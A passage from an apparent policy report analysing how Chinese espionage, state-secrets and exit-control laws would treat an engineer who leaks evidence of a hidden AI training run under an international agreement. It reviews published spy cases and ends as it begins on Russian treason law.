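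Article 111 punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence for an organisation, institution or individual abroad. The recipient does not have to be a spy agency. The sentence is normally five to 10 years, but it is 10 years to life if the circumstances are especially serious and five years or less if they are relatively minor.

Article 113 allows the death penalty for both crimes if they cause extremely serious harm or the circumstances are extremely grave. It also lets courts confiscate the offender's property. Courts still impose death sentences. In November 2026, China announced one for an official surnamed Ma who had passed secrets to a foreign intelligence service, according to The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power* (2026).

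The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence", which Article 111 leaves undefined, in its *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), in force since January 2001. Intelligence means matters that bear on national security and interests and that either are not yet public or, under the relevant rules, should not become public. They do not have to be classified. The court also tied sentences to the kind of material, using China's three classification levels, here called top secret, secret and confidential, from highest to lowest.

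| What the offender provided | Sentence under Article 111 |
|---|---|
| One top-secret item, or at least three secret items | 10 years to life, with death possible in the gravest cases |
| One secret item, or at least three confidential items | Five to 10 years |
| One or two confidential items, or unclassified intelligence | Up to five years in prison, or a lighter penalty |

The sentence in the bottom row can increase with the harm caused. If unclassified intelligence causes serious harm to national security and interests, the sentence is five to 10 years, or 10 years to life if the harm is especially serious.

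Before the 2023 revision, judges could already imprison someone for providing unpublished, unclassified material abroad, because the court's 2001 definition of intelligence uses almost the same words about national security and interests as the revision does. Foreign lawyers nevertheless presented the protection of unclassified documents as one of the main changes, and Allen & Overy warned clients that providing unmarked items abroad could now be illegal. The revision's new category of protected documents seems to add only material that does not qualify as intelligence, such as published information. Article 111 has no equivalent category, so providing such material should lead only to administrative penalties unless another crime applies.

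### What makes a training record a state secret

The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024 with effect from that May, sets out how information becomes officially secret. A state secret is information that bears on national security and interests, that officials have designated through the legal procedure, and that is restricted to a limited group for a limited time. The fields the law lists include science and technology. Central and provincial bodies, and organisations they authorise, can classify information at all three levels of secrecy, while city-level bodies can use only the lower two.

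An AI company cannot simply declare its own files state secrets. But if the government ordered the hidden training run as a secret project, the company's records would take their classification from that project under Article 18. If the company hid the run for commercial reasons and never told the government, the records would probably be unclassified. The engineer might not know which is true, particularly if managers have told staff little.

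The law requires secret documents to carry a mark, but under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation, a person can be punished over an unmarked item as if it were a state secret if they know or should know that it bears on national security and interests. The State Secrets Law also covers data that become secret when combined. For example, a year of electricity bills together with records of chip deliveries and staff rosters could reveal an undeclared training run, even though a single bill may reveal little.

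If a case reaches prosecutors, national or provincial secrecy officials decide whether the material was a state secret or intelligence and how much harm its release did. They can decide this after the engineer has sent the material, when they already know how much embarrassment it caused. The engineer therefore has to predict their decision before sending it.

Even records that officials found harmless to national security might be trade secrets, which could give the company a legal complaint against the engineer unrelated to espionage. Trade-secret rules that took effect in June 2026 expressly cover data, algorithms and code, according to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026).

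### Foreign criticism and the ministry's reply

Foreign governments and companies mostly objected to how vague the revised law was. In June 2023 the US government's counter-intelligence centre, NCSC (2023), complained that the law covered any documents or data related to national security interests "without defining terms". It also warned of legal risks for foreign companies, journalists, academics and researchers. According to CISTEC, Michael Hart, head of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, feared that officials would reclassify ordinary economic information. US travel advice at the time warned that Chinese officers might detain Americans for accessing publicly available material.

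The MSS responded on 4 August 2023 in a statement that CISTEC translated in full. The ministry argued that every country protects itself against spies and many have similar laws, and it denied that the revision was aimed at companies and people working lawfully in China. It defended the wording about documents and data by saying that the definition covers only *illegal* conduct and sets a clear boundary, and that many countries treat obtaining or leaking material that harms their security or interests as espionage.

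The comparison with other countries is partly valid. American law punishes the unauthorised disclosure of "information relating to the national defense", and prosecutors need not prove that it was classified. Britain's National Security Act 2023 protects restricted information by reference to the country's "safety or interests", a phrase it does not define closely either. An employee who secretly sold evidence of an American or British project to a foreign government could also go to prison.

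The ministry's argument that the law forbids only illegal acts is weaker, because it does little to explain which acts those are. The State Secrets Law restricts who may send classified material abroad, but for unclassified material, Article 4 uses the word "illegally" without identifying the rule that someone would have to break. The ministry's claim that the boundary is clear is also hard to reconcile with the sixth item in Article 4, "other espionage activities". Similar wording in another country's law would give officials less discretion if independent courts decided its meaning, but Article 2 of China's law places counter-espionage work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

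This uncertainty matters a great deal for a foreign consultant doing market research, but less for the engineer, who would be secretly giving foreigners unpublished evidence in return for millions of dollars. That is close to the centre of what the law prohibits, and the remaining doubts are mostly about the recipient and how severe the punishment would be.

### The engineer and three possible recipients

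Suppose the engineer sends records of the undeclared training run to a foreign spy agency, a foreign ministry's reward office, or an international body set up to enforce the AI agreement. None of the records is classified. They show dates, the number of chips and the amount of computation.

| Recipient | The engineer makes contact but sends nothing | The engineer sends the records |
|---|---|---|
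| Foreign spy agency | Probably espionage if the engineer offers to help; a crime if the engineer accepts a task | Espionage, with Articles 110 and 111 of the Criminal Law both available |
| Foreign ministry's reward office | Unclear | Espionage, and a crime under Article 111 if the records count as intelligence |
| International treaty body | Unclear | The same as for the reward office, unless Chinese law permits the disclosure |

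The records would very likely count as intelligence. They are unpublished, and the engineer would struggle to argue that they have no bearing on national security and interests. A foreign government would pay millions for them because they show a state breaking a security agreement. The starting sentence for unclassified intelligence is five years or less, but prosecutors could cite sanctions or the collapse of the agreement as serious harm and ask for more. The engineer might answer that the harm came from the violation, and that exposing it served China's true interests. However, the Counter-Espionage Law, the State Secrets Law and Article 111 contain no exception for evidence of wrongdoing.

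**A foreign spy agency.** Offering to help the CIA could already be *tóukào*. If an officer replies asking for particular logs and the engineer agrees, the engineer has accepted a task. That is also a crime under Article 110 if it endangers national security, even if the logs never arrive. It is less clear whether a public advertisement counts as a "task", because it is addressed to everyone and assigns nothing to anyone in particular, but a prosecutor could argue that the engineer accepted the task by replying. Sending the records is a further crime under Article 111. It also counts as colluding with a spy organisation under the first item in Article 4, since the 2017 rules define collusion to include carrying out espionage on a foreign organisation's instructions.

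**A foreign ministry's reward office** is not a spy agency on its face, so the engineer would probably fall under the third item in Article 4. That item covers stealing, buying or providing material, and has no equivalent of *tóukào*. It therefore doesn't clearly cover an engineer who only asks about the terms, although officials could turn to "other espionage activities". Going through the ministry's embassy in Beijing would make no difference, because the 2017 rules treat a foreign organisation's branches in China as foreign.

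The MSS could easily erase the distinction between the two recipients. A reward office would probably share good evidence with its country's intelligence agencies, and might ask them to check it. The MSS could then declare the office their agent, which would also expose the engineer to the heavier range in Article 110. Even if the foreign government promised that its programme was separate from intelligence work, the MSS would decide whether to believe it. Prosecutors might also consider Article 102, which carries 10 years to life for conspiring with a foreign state against China's security, though Article 111 fits the conduct more closely.

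An international treaty body based in Geneva or Vienna is still a foreign organisation, and neither the Counter-Espionage Law nor the 2017 rules exempt bodies that China has joined. If the treaty did not mention whistleblowers, the engineer's position would be much the same as with the reward office.

China could change this by consenting to the kind of programme that Baker and colleagues propose, in which employees meet inspectors under agreed limits. A disclosure that Chinese law authorised would no longer be illegal, so neither the third item in Article 4 nor Article 111 would apply to it. The State Secrets Law already allows organisations to provide state secrets abroad under official rules, but this permission would not cover the engineer, who would be acting without the company's approval. A law implementing the agreement would have to give individual employees their own right to speak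 and specify what they could hand over.

The hardest case is one where China has ratified an agreement that promises such a right but has passed no law to implement it. The engineer could argue that a disclosure the state had promised to allow cannot be illegal. Neither the Counter-Espionage Law nor the State Secrets Law contains a rule for conflicts with treaties. A court might accept the argument, but the engineer would be making it as a defendant, against a government that had already broken the same agreement by hiding the training run.

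## Chinese cases: people who reported, and people who were sentenced

Chinese officials have discretion to spare spies who come forward, but outsiders can judge how they use it only from the cases the authorities choose to publicise. These accounts usually give only the offender's surname and do not name the foreign country involved.

### Zhang, who told his employer

In June 2026 the MSS published the case of Zhang, who had worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China and then gone abroad for postdoctoral research. There he met Bu, who claimed to be a project manager at an investment consultancy. Bu treated him to dinners and trips, gave him gifts, praised his academic talent and offered him well-paid work as an adviser. The assignments were about academic topics in Zhang's field, so he signed a contract.

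Shortly before Zhang finished his research, Bu learned that Zhang would be joining a defence institute in China and introduced him to Mai, supposedly the consultancy's head for China. Bu and Mai began asking about Zhang's earlier research and the progress of classified projects. Zhang gave them some internal information from his doctoral years because he liked them and had signed the contract, according to Global Times.

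After Zhang returned to China, Bu and Mai asked him about the core components of a piece of equipment. He changed the subject and ended the conversation. His new employer had repeatedly trained him in counter-espionage, and he began to suspect who Bu and Mai were. He refused to help them any further, and they gave up. Later, in a routine one-to-one talk, he told his employer what had happened. The employer told the state security organs, which found that Bu and Mai worked for a foreign intelligence service that had picked Zhang as a target when he first arrived abroad.

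The MSS gave four reasons for taking no legal action:

- Zhang reported the matter voluntarily.
- While he was abroad, he did not know who Bu and Mai really were.
- He cut off contact when he noticed suspicious signs.
- The information he disclosed had not caused serious harm.

Officials counted Zhang's disclosure as voluntary, even though it was not prompt and came in a conversation that his employer had arranged. By then he had moved home, started a job and fended off his contacts.

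An engineer who answered a foreign government's public offer would have a weaker case. The engineer would know from the start who was paying, so the second reason would not apply and the third would apply only loosely. If the evidence led to sanctions against China, officials would be unlikely to accept that it had done no serious harm.

### Hou, who signed a similar contract

In January 2013 a Chinese defence institute sent Hou, one of its researchers, to an American university as a visiting scholar. Two months later, a professor there introduced him to "Jacob", who said his consultancy was interested in Chinese "intelligent software" and its market. After months of dinners and outings, Jacob offered Hou a consulting contract that paid $600 to $700 per job. Hou's first reports were two pages long and used public information on subjects such as hydrogen storage and solar materials.

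That July, while Hou's wife and son were visiting, Jacob told him to start answering prepared questions in person, in sessions of at least an hour. Hou realised that Jacob was probably an intelligence officer, but agreed because he feared for his family's safety, according to Reuters' *China says it uncovered another spying case in US*. Jacob paid about $1,000 for sessions that touched on defence. Hou returned to China around the start of 2014 and continued to meet American officers at conferences abroad.

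Chinese state security officers questioned Hou in 2014, but he did not confess. They detained him in July 2021. Officials concluded that he had passed on two top-secret, three secret and six confidential items, according to a summary of a CCTV programme posted by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By October 2023 his case had gone to a court in Chengdu. No verdict appears to have been published.

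According to the summary, Hou became guilty of espionage as soon as he signed the consulting contract, because signing a cooperation agreement is one way of joining a spy organisation. This is doubtful, since he still believed he was working for a consultancy. If the summary is right, Zhang committed the same crime when he signed his own contract, and avoided prison only because officials chose to be lenient.

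### The official whom foreign officers blackmailed

In November 2026 a publisher linked to China's state secrecy regulator announced that a court had sentenced an official surnamed Ma to death. A foreign intelligence officer called "Kailin" had befriended Ma during his posting abroad. CBS News' *Chinese official sentenced to death for spying and leaking "top secret" information* (2026) reports that Kailin used learning Chinese as a pretext. Their talks moved on to politics and to China's operations and staff in the host country, and Ma disclosed a lot of information, including an internal telephone directory.

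Kailin then introduced a colleague, who threatened to report these disclosures to the Chinese authorities unless Ma cooperated. Ma signed an agreement with clauses on "confidentiality" and "loyalty", and received a monthly payment and a laptop for sending intelligence. After returning to China, he sent more than 100 reports containing 35 items that officials later judged to be state secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese official sentenced to death for leaking secrets to foreign country* (2026). He received over 1 million yuan ($150,000), or roughly 10,000 yuan a report. The court also confiscated all his property. The Straits Times did not report how investigators caught him, which court tried him or whether he had already been executed.

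The threat worked because Ma expected his own government to punish him for what he had already said. If he had been able to count on leniency, he could have gone to the Chinese embassy instead. But officials decide whether to grant leniency, so he would have been confessing without knowing what would follow. Severe penalties can therefore help foreign recruiters keep control of people they have compromised, which gives the MSS a good reason to publicise cases like Zhang's.

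A foreign government that held the engineer's first message could make the same threat. But it would have some reason not to, because people would soon stop replying to a reward programme known for blackmail.

### Two technicians who looked for a buyer

Foreign officers approached Zhang, Hou and Ma. Huang Yu and Liu made the first move themselves, as someone answering a public offer would.

Huang was a computer technician at an institute in Sichuan that helped develop ciphers for the government and the military. After the institute sacked him in 2004 for poor performance, he contacted a foreign spy organisation online and offered it documents. It paid him $10,000 at first and then $5,000 a month. When he began to run out of documents, he took more from his wife and brother-in-law, who also worked with secrets. By 2011 he had supplied over 150,000 documents for $700,000, according to SHINE's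 *Death sentence over selling of state secrets*. His frequent travel and sudden wealth gave him away. CCTV revealed his death sentence in 2016. It said the leaks began in 2002, which doesn't fit with the 2004 sacking that supposedly prompted them.

The courts also sentenced Huang's wife to five years in prison and his brother-in-law to three, both for negligence. The authorities punished 29 former colleagues, but CCTV did not explain how. The engineer's colleagues might remember this when deciding whether to report a suspicion.

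Liu, an assistant engineer at a research institute, believed his employer had unfairly denied him promotion. He copied classified files before resigning, ran up debts by speculating in shares, then offered the files to a foreign spy agency. The agency got them very cheaply and broke off contact, so he spent six months travelling through several countries looking for other buyers. The MSS said its surveillance had detected his contacts with foreign agencies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fully Admitted to Espionage Crimes*. Officers gathered evidence before arresting him. He confessed during the investigation but was sentenced to death, Global Times' *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* (2025) reports.

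Liu's buyer cheated him, and he had no way to complain. A government that had publicly promised a reward would damage its programme if it cheated an informant who could prove it, although the informant would find it hard to publicise the broken promise from inside China.

### Small jobs from online contacts

On 26 November 2026 the MSS published three cases in which foreign agents had approached people through social media. An unemployed man agreed to photograph places near the border for 500 yuan ($70) per assignment. He was suspicious of the person hiring him but still sent dozens of pictures, including some of military installations. Another man photographed a military site for a woman he had met online and considered his girlfriend. The ministry said the authorities had dealt with both men under the law, but did not mention any sentences.

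The third, a taxi driver surnamed Luo, agreed to collect a laptop that an online acquaintance had supposedly left at a secret facility. Security guards stopped him and told him no such employee worked there, and he promptly reported the incident. Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases involving online romance* (2026) doesn't mention any punishment or reward for him.

For people like these, the reward for reporting can be worth more than the pay for spying. If the unemployed man had reported his recruiter at once, he could have received up to 10,000 yuan under the lowest level of the 2022 rules, as much as the pay for 20 assignments. An engineer offered $3 million would gain far more from spying than from reporting, so fear of punishment has to be the main deterrent.

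### Technology employees

No publicised case appears to involve an employee of an AI company. The closest case is that of the overseas market director of a leading Chinese technology firm. In 2016 a foreign organisation telephoned him during a business trip and offered 1,000 yuan for information about his employer. He later charged up to 3,000 yuan a time. Between 2020 and 2022 he moved between several leading firms to collect more material, gave more than 600 paid consultations and earned over 2 million yuan, about $275,000, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm employee punished for leaking confidential information* (2025). The MSS said the authorities had prosecuted him and his accomplices, but did not give their sentences. It did not name his employers, so some may well have been developing AI.

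In April 2026 the ministry also publicised the case of a former semiconductor engineer who had given his old company's production processes to a foreign organisation. Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026) describes the processes as trade secrets.

Both men passed on commercial knowledge. The case of Dong, an employee of a large unnamed company, is closer to exposing a violation. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, he sent foreign authorities details of export cargoes, shipping routes and transaction values, and foreign parties then intercepted the company's ships and imposed sanctions. If the cargoes broke foreign sanctions, he was doing much the same as an engineer who exposes a hidden training run. The ministry blamed him for major economic losses and for harming national interests, and said he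 acted out of resentment over performance reviews.

A university scholar surnamed Li offered a company's data to an academic linked to a foreign non-governmental organisation, hoping for help publishing in prestigious journals. Global Times' *State security authorities disclose espionage case involving Chinese scholar* (2025) reports that the authorities stepped in before the data left China. The ministry treated this as espionage too, although it involved no payment. It announced no punishment.

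### How much early reporting helped

In June 2023 a student surnamed He called the ministry's hotline and claimed that he had refused a foreign agency's request for official documents and "tricked" it into paying him tens of thousands of yuan, so that the ministry could catch it. China Daily's *Debt-laden student worked with spies* reports that he was in debt, had in fact joined the agency, and wanted to find out whether the ministry was investigating him. After officers saw through his story, he confessed fully and provided useful leads. He received a lenient punishment, according to Global Times' *China's state security authority unveils details of college student* (2024).

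| Person | How the authorities found out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Luo, taxi driver | He reported promptly | No punishment reported |
| Zhang, defence researcher | He told his employer after breaking off contact | No legal action |
| He, student | He called the hotline with a false story | Lenient punishment |
| Hou, defence researcher | Not disclosed; he did not confess when questioned in 2014 | Sent for trial; no known verdict |
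| Liu, former assistant engineer | Surveillance | Death sentence |
| Huang, former technician | Travel and unexplained wealth | Death sentence |
| Ma, official | Not disclosed | Death sentence |

People who reported earlier fared better, but they had also given away less. The effects of reporting early and leaking less are hard to separate, because a person who reports early also stops leaking early. Zhang's and Hou's cases are the most similar, but they differ in both respects.

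Another case suggests that a lack of harm can be enough by itself for leniency. While abroad, a man took invented secrets to a foreign embassy, declared that he wanted to defect and left with 5,600 yuan. The authorities investigated when he came home, and he confessed and expressed remorse. They let him off with a warning, according to Global Times. An engineer who had contacted a reward office without sending evidence might hope for similar treatment, though the authorities would probably worry more about someone who had real secrets to sell.

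The ministry also notes what people did once they became suspicious. Zhang stopped, but Hou and the unemployed photographer carried on. *Chinese arms executive held for leaking secrets to two countries* (Varma, 2026) reports that an arms-trade executive, whose arrest the MSS announced in August 2026, also kept selling contracts and briefings to a foreign diplomat after realising that the diplomat was probably an intelligence officer.

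Most of these people leaked material over months or years, so they had many chances to stop before the damage became serious. But someone offering a reward for proof of a treaty violation wants convincing evidence before paying, perhaps all of it at once. An engineer who had sent that evidence could no longer limit the harm by reporting to the authorities, and could offer them only a confession and any new information about the foreign programme or other informants.

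### What the authorities leave out

Chinese courts typically do not publish information about state security cases, according to the Associated Press's *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026). Reuters could not verify the account of Ma's case. Several international news agencies covered the case, but all relied on the same social media post, so their reports do not corroborate one another. China also treats its execution figures as a state secret, according to The Independent's *Chinese engineer sentenced to death for leaking state secrets*.

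The authorities can wait years before publicising a case. Nessuno tocchi Caino's *China* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the MSS described the case of a ministry official sentenced in February 2019. The court had given him a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which is usually commuted to life imprisonment. Because of such delays, a run of death sentences publicised in 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that courts have become harsher.

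Li Wei, a security expert at a Chinese state-linked institute, said that the ministry's posts deter people who might otherwise work for foreign agencies (Liu, 2024, *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision*). Publicizing death sentences serves that purpose, while publicizing Zhang's case encourages people who are already involved to come forward. The ministry would have little reason to publicize a case in which someone reported promptly and still went to prison, because it would work against both aims. Such cases may exist, so the published ones can't show how often early reporting fails to keep people out of prison.

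False accusations and acquittals are just as hard to find. More than 99 per cent of Chinese criminal cases end in a guilty verdict, according to Radio Free Asia's *All eyes on spies as US and China trade espionage accusations*. The article also quotes Feng Chongyi, the Sydney scholar, who believes that security officers "have a strong motive to fabricate false accusations to gain merit". No published case confirms this, but the ministry would be unlikely to publish one that did.

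## Employer checks and travel controls on Chinese AI staff

The criminal law applies once an engineer has acted, or tried to act, for a foreign government. Two other kinds of control apply to AI employees who are not suspected of anything. Rules that the MSS issued in 2021 require employers to train and monitor their staff, and officials can impose exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country. In 2026 the government extended its travel controls to private AI companies, partly through a published regulation and partly, according to anonymous sources, through unpublished instructions.

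### What employers must do

The ministry issued its provisions on counter-espionage precautions on 26 April 2021, and they took effect at once. A senior ministry official cited growing foreign espionage and said that some core areas had weak precautions and lacked accountability (Zhang, *Security officials release anti-espionage regulations*, 2021).

Article 8 of the provisions, which CISTEC translated, applies to every organisation in China, including small AI start-ups. Each must train its staff to guard against spying, must promptly report suspicious conduct to the state security organs, and must help officers carrying out their lawful duties.

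Organisations that the state security organs list as "key units" have to do much more. The organs draw up the list with other government departments and revise it periodically. They consider what kind of organisation it is, its industry, the level of secrets it handles, how much it deals with foreigners, and whether it has already had a national security case. They then notify each key unit in writing. Of the nine duties in Article 9, these would affect an AI employee most:

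- The company screens people before they start work that involves secrets, and has them sign an undertaking on security precautions.
- Staff who handle secrets or deal with foreigners report matters that touch on national security to the company.
- The company briefs staff before they travel abroad, supervises them while they are away and interviews them when they return.
- It plans precautions for exchanges and joint work with foreigners.

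Screening and signed undertakings apply only to staff who handle secrets, but the travel briefings and interviews apply to anyone the company sends abroad. Zhang, the defence researcher who escaped punishment, told his employer about his foreign contacts in a similar routine talk. The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law wrote the key-unit system into statute and required key units to check on former staff for as long as secrecy restrictions bind them.

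State security officers can inspect any organisation's precautions if the head of a bureau at city level or above approves. A tip from the public is enough reason, so a call to the 12339 hotline about one employee could lead to an inspection of the whole company. Officers can question staff, read documents, examine electronic devices and test networks remotely, though they must announce the time and scope of a remote test beforehand.

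The penalties for a careless employer are mild. State security organs can order it to fix the problem, summon its managers if it doesn't, and recommend that their supervisors discipline them. But the organs can issue such an order simply because a spying case has occurred at the company, which gives employers good reason to watch their staff closely. They can also reward a company whose precautions work especially well.

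### Whether AI companies are on the list

No AI company is publicly known to be a key unit, but the provisions do not require anyone to publish the lists of key units. Global Times' *China adopts new anti-espionage regulation* (2021) describes the lists as covering companies and organisations "susceptible to foreign infiltration". Large AI companies meet several of the criteria, since they work in a sensitive industry and many have foreign customers and research partners. A company doing a secret training run on government orders would almost certainly qualify.

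Some companies might have similar duties without being listed. Article 10 requires operators of critical information infrastructure to screen staff in key posts. This infrastructure consists of networks and computer systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. Large cloud computing companies, several of which also develop AI, could be among these operators.

If an engineer's employer is hiding a training run, the managers who would interview the engineer after a trip abroad are the people whose conduct the engineer might expose. Even innocently raising doubts about the run with them could lead them to watch the engineer more closely.

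### Exit bans before 2026

Two laws already let the government stop citizens from leaving the country on security grounds. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, passed in 2012, lets a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, bar a citizen from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests.

Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law also lets the MSS bar citizens from leaving China if they might endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests once abroad. The MSS sets the length of the ban, as the article specifies only "a certain period". Under the same article, a state security organ at provincial level or above can have border officers stop anyone it suspects of espionage from leaving.

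The authorities can use the first power based on a prediction about what might happen abroad, even if they don't suspect the person of spying. Both laws already let them stop some people from leaving without a criminal investigation. The 2026 regulation therefore closed a smaller gap than some observers quoted by Asia Times (2026) believed, since those observers thought that the authorities could previously stop a person from leaving only during such an investigation.

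### The Manus affair

The best-known exit ban in the AI industry concerns Manus, a start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country while investigating the purchase. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal, and Meta has since begun separating their operations and data systems.

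Moving their company's headquarters out of China did not protect the founders. Officials worried about losing technology and skilled people, and they could use the founders' presence in China as leverage over an American buyer even if neither founder was a spy.

### From advice to permission

State-owned companies have long held the passports of their senior executives, and Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers for years. Private AI companies faced fewer restrictions, but in March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because of concerns about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans, but they did not always need approval.

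On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval to travel abroad. Its report, which ThePrint republished, cited anonymous sources, who said agencies had notified founders, researchers and executives, choosing them for their importance to the country and not just their rank or employer. It is unclear how many people the rule covers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

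The technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had asked some staff to hand in their passports, as Prior notes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg, says the practice is spreading to other companies. But the Bloomberg report mentions passports only at state-owned companies, so the evidence that other private companies collect them is thin.

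No published law or regulation sets out the approval requirement. Many news outlets repeated Bloomberg's account, which makes it look better confirmed than it is. The account is still plausible because it fits the earlier advice to executives and what state companies already do.

### The regulation in force since 15 September 2026

On 31 July 2026 China's State Council published a regulation on exit and entry, which took effect on 15 September (State Council, 2026). The regulation is public, unlike the approval requirement. Most of its 19 articles cover matters unrelated to technology, such as travel warnings, false visa applications and the agencies that help people emigrate.

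Article 4 adds three grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving the country. One covers people detained for passport fraud or illegal border crossing. The table shows the other two alongside Article 33.

| Ground for the ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Departure might endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests (Article 33) | MSS | "A certain period" |
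| Suspected espionage (Article 33) | State security organ at provincial level or above | Not stated |
| Unlawful or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests (Article 4) | State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years from return to China |
| Breach of rules such as export controls, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Article 4) | Commerce ministry or another State Council department | Not stated |

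The last ground is narrower than press summaries suggest. Prior describes a power to hold engineers "if their expertise threatens" China's security, and says the restrictions target people working in batteries, rare earths and AI. But Article 4 names no industry, and expertise alone is not enough for a ban. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, point out that the person must have broken a rule, and that officials may not ban anyone merely because of their job or employer.

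CISTEC reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. The article's wording supports Song and Guan's narrower reading, but that reading may not protect an engineer much, since the MSS can still use Article 33, which does not require a violation.

Whether the technology ground covers the engineer depends on what they send. Model code or details of a training method might be controlled technology. A record showing only dates and the number of chips probably isn't, although the words "and other regulations" give officials some discretion. The ground for activities abroad fits better if the engineer hands over the evidence at a conference in Singapore and then flies home. "Unlawful" is broader than "criminal", so officials could ban the engineer from leaving again even if prosecutors never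 brought charges.

### Notice and appeal

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. Song and Guan present this as an improvement, and it probably is one for ordinary export-control disputes. But the authority may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception would nearly always cover someone suspected of answering a foreign reward offer.

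Such a person might therefore learn of the ban only at the airport. Border officers would explain only what the authority that imposed the ban had told them to explain.

The regulation does not create an appeal body. Chinese administrative law generally lets a person ask a ministry to reconsider its own decision, and then sue or take the matter to the State Council. An engineer using this route would first have to find out which ministry had imposed the ban, and then ask that ministry to reverse its own decision on a question of national security.

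### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026, two weeks after the regulation took effect, Bloomberg reported that China had extended the travel controls to the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies. These relatives now needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The requirement was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement, and the government planned to add more people over time.

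This claim also relies on anonymous sources. The regulation contains no rule about the relatives of technical staff, and Song and Guan say it does not introduce a new exit approval system. The family rule must therefore have another basis, which the government has not disclosed.

Asia Times describes a precedent in the rare-earth industry. Under trial measures in parts of China, relatives of companies' core staff had to apply well before travelling, and employees in key posts had to report their children's plans to study abroad. The measures also barred such staff from working for similar foreign companies for three years after leaving their jobs. This precedent makes Bloomberg's account of AI families more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

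### Beijing's reasons and the objections

The regulation is officially meant to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests" and protect travellers' lawful rights, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The concern about technology is that export controls on equipment do little good if the people who know how to make it can leave the country. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times wrote that foreign companies had got round China's export controls by offering its engineers higher pay, green cards and shares to build identical factories elsewhere.

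Beijing's interest in AI staff follows the same reasoning, and Meta's purchase of Manus increased its concern. It is doubtful that the purchase caused the new controls. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the approval requirement was not necessarily linked to Manus, and the advice to avoid the United States came months before Meta's offer.

AI companies and their employees have not publicly objected, which is unsurprising because the authorities would notice. Most criticism comes from outsiders. Bloomberg noted that the controls could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep staff, and might push ambitious engineers to go abroad early in their careers, before they are put on a travel-control list. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that limits on skilled workers would do more damage than limits on moving money. Prior quotes her as saying, "You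 cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane."

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, objected to how vague the security grounds are. He said outsiders would learn how China applies them only from actual cases, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). No case under the technology ground appears to be public yet.

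### How travel controls weaken a foreign reward offer

If a government offers $3 million for proof of a hidden training run, the engineer who provides it can safely enjoy the money only outside China. Inside the country, the sum would be hard to explain, because it is 60 times the annual household foreign-exchange quota of $50,000. Garcia-Herrero says the authorities are putting more pressure on the people and agents who help money get around the quota. Money kept in a foreign account is worth little to someone who can't leave China.

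The foreign government could also promise a new home and identity, which may matter more to a frightened engineer than the money. But it could not get the engineer through Chinese border control. It would also need weeks to check the evidence before paying, and the MSS could secretly impose an exit ban in that time. An engineer who needs approval for each trip must also tell the authorities about the journey in advance.

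Relatives are a further difficulty. Suppose the engineer is at a conference abroad, with official approval, while a spouse and daughter remain in Hangzhou. The engineer could accept the reward and stay abroad. But if the reported family rule covers the spouse and daughter, officials could then keep them in China by refusing permission to travel, without accusing either of anything. The engineer would have to choose between the family and the foreign government's protection.

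The reported approval rule applies to people whom officials consider strategically important, and those are the researchers and managers with the best evidence of a secret training run. Electricians, guards, chip suppliers and junior operators are less likely to need approval and could probably travel more easily, but most of them could show only that a data centre exists, not what is being trained there. If the government had ordered the run itself, it could require approval for every participant, but other parties to the agreement might notice if a group of well-known researchers all stopped attending conferences abroad.

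The controls would also complicate the cooperative whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues propose. If inspectors wanted to interview Chinese staff in Geneva, the Chinese government could block the meetings by withholding travel approval without giving a reason. The agreement would need to guarantee travel for employees and their families, or provide for private interviews inside China.

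## Russia's treason law and its terms for those who report

A Russian engineer who sold evidence of a hidden training run would face a much longer sentence than a Chinese engineer would. Article 275 of Russia's Criminal Code punishes treason with 12 to 20 years in prison, or life. Unlike China's Criminal Law, it has no lower sentencing range for information that was never secret. But Russia does promise to release some offenders who report themselves in time.

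### Four forms of treason

Only a Russian citizen can commit treason, which can involve helping a foreign state, a foreign or international organisation, or a representative of any of these. A 2025 notice from the local government of Neya, a town north-east of Moscow, lists the four forms of treason under current law.

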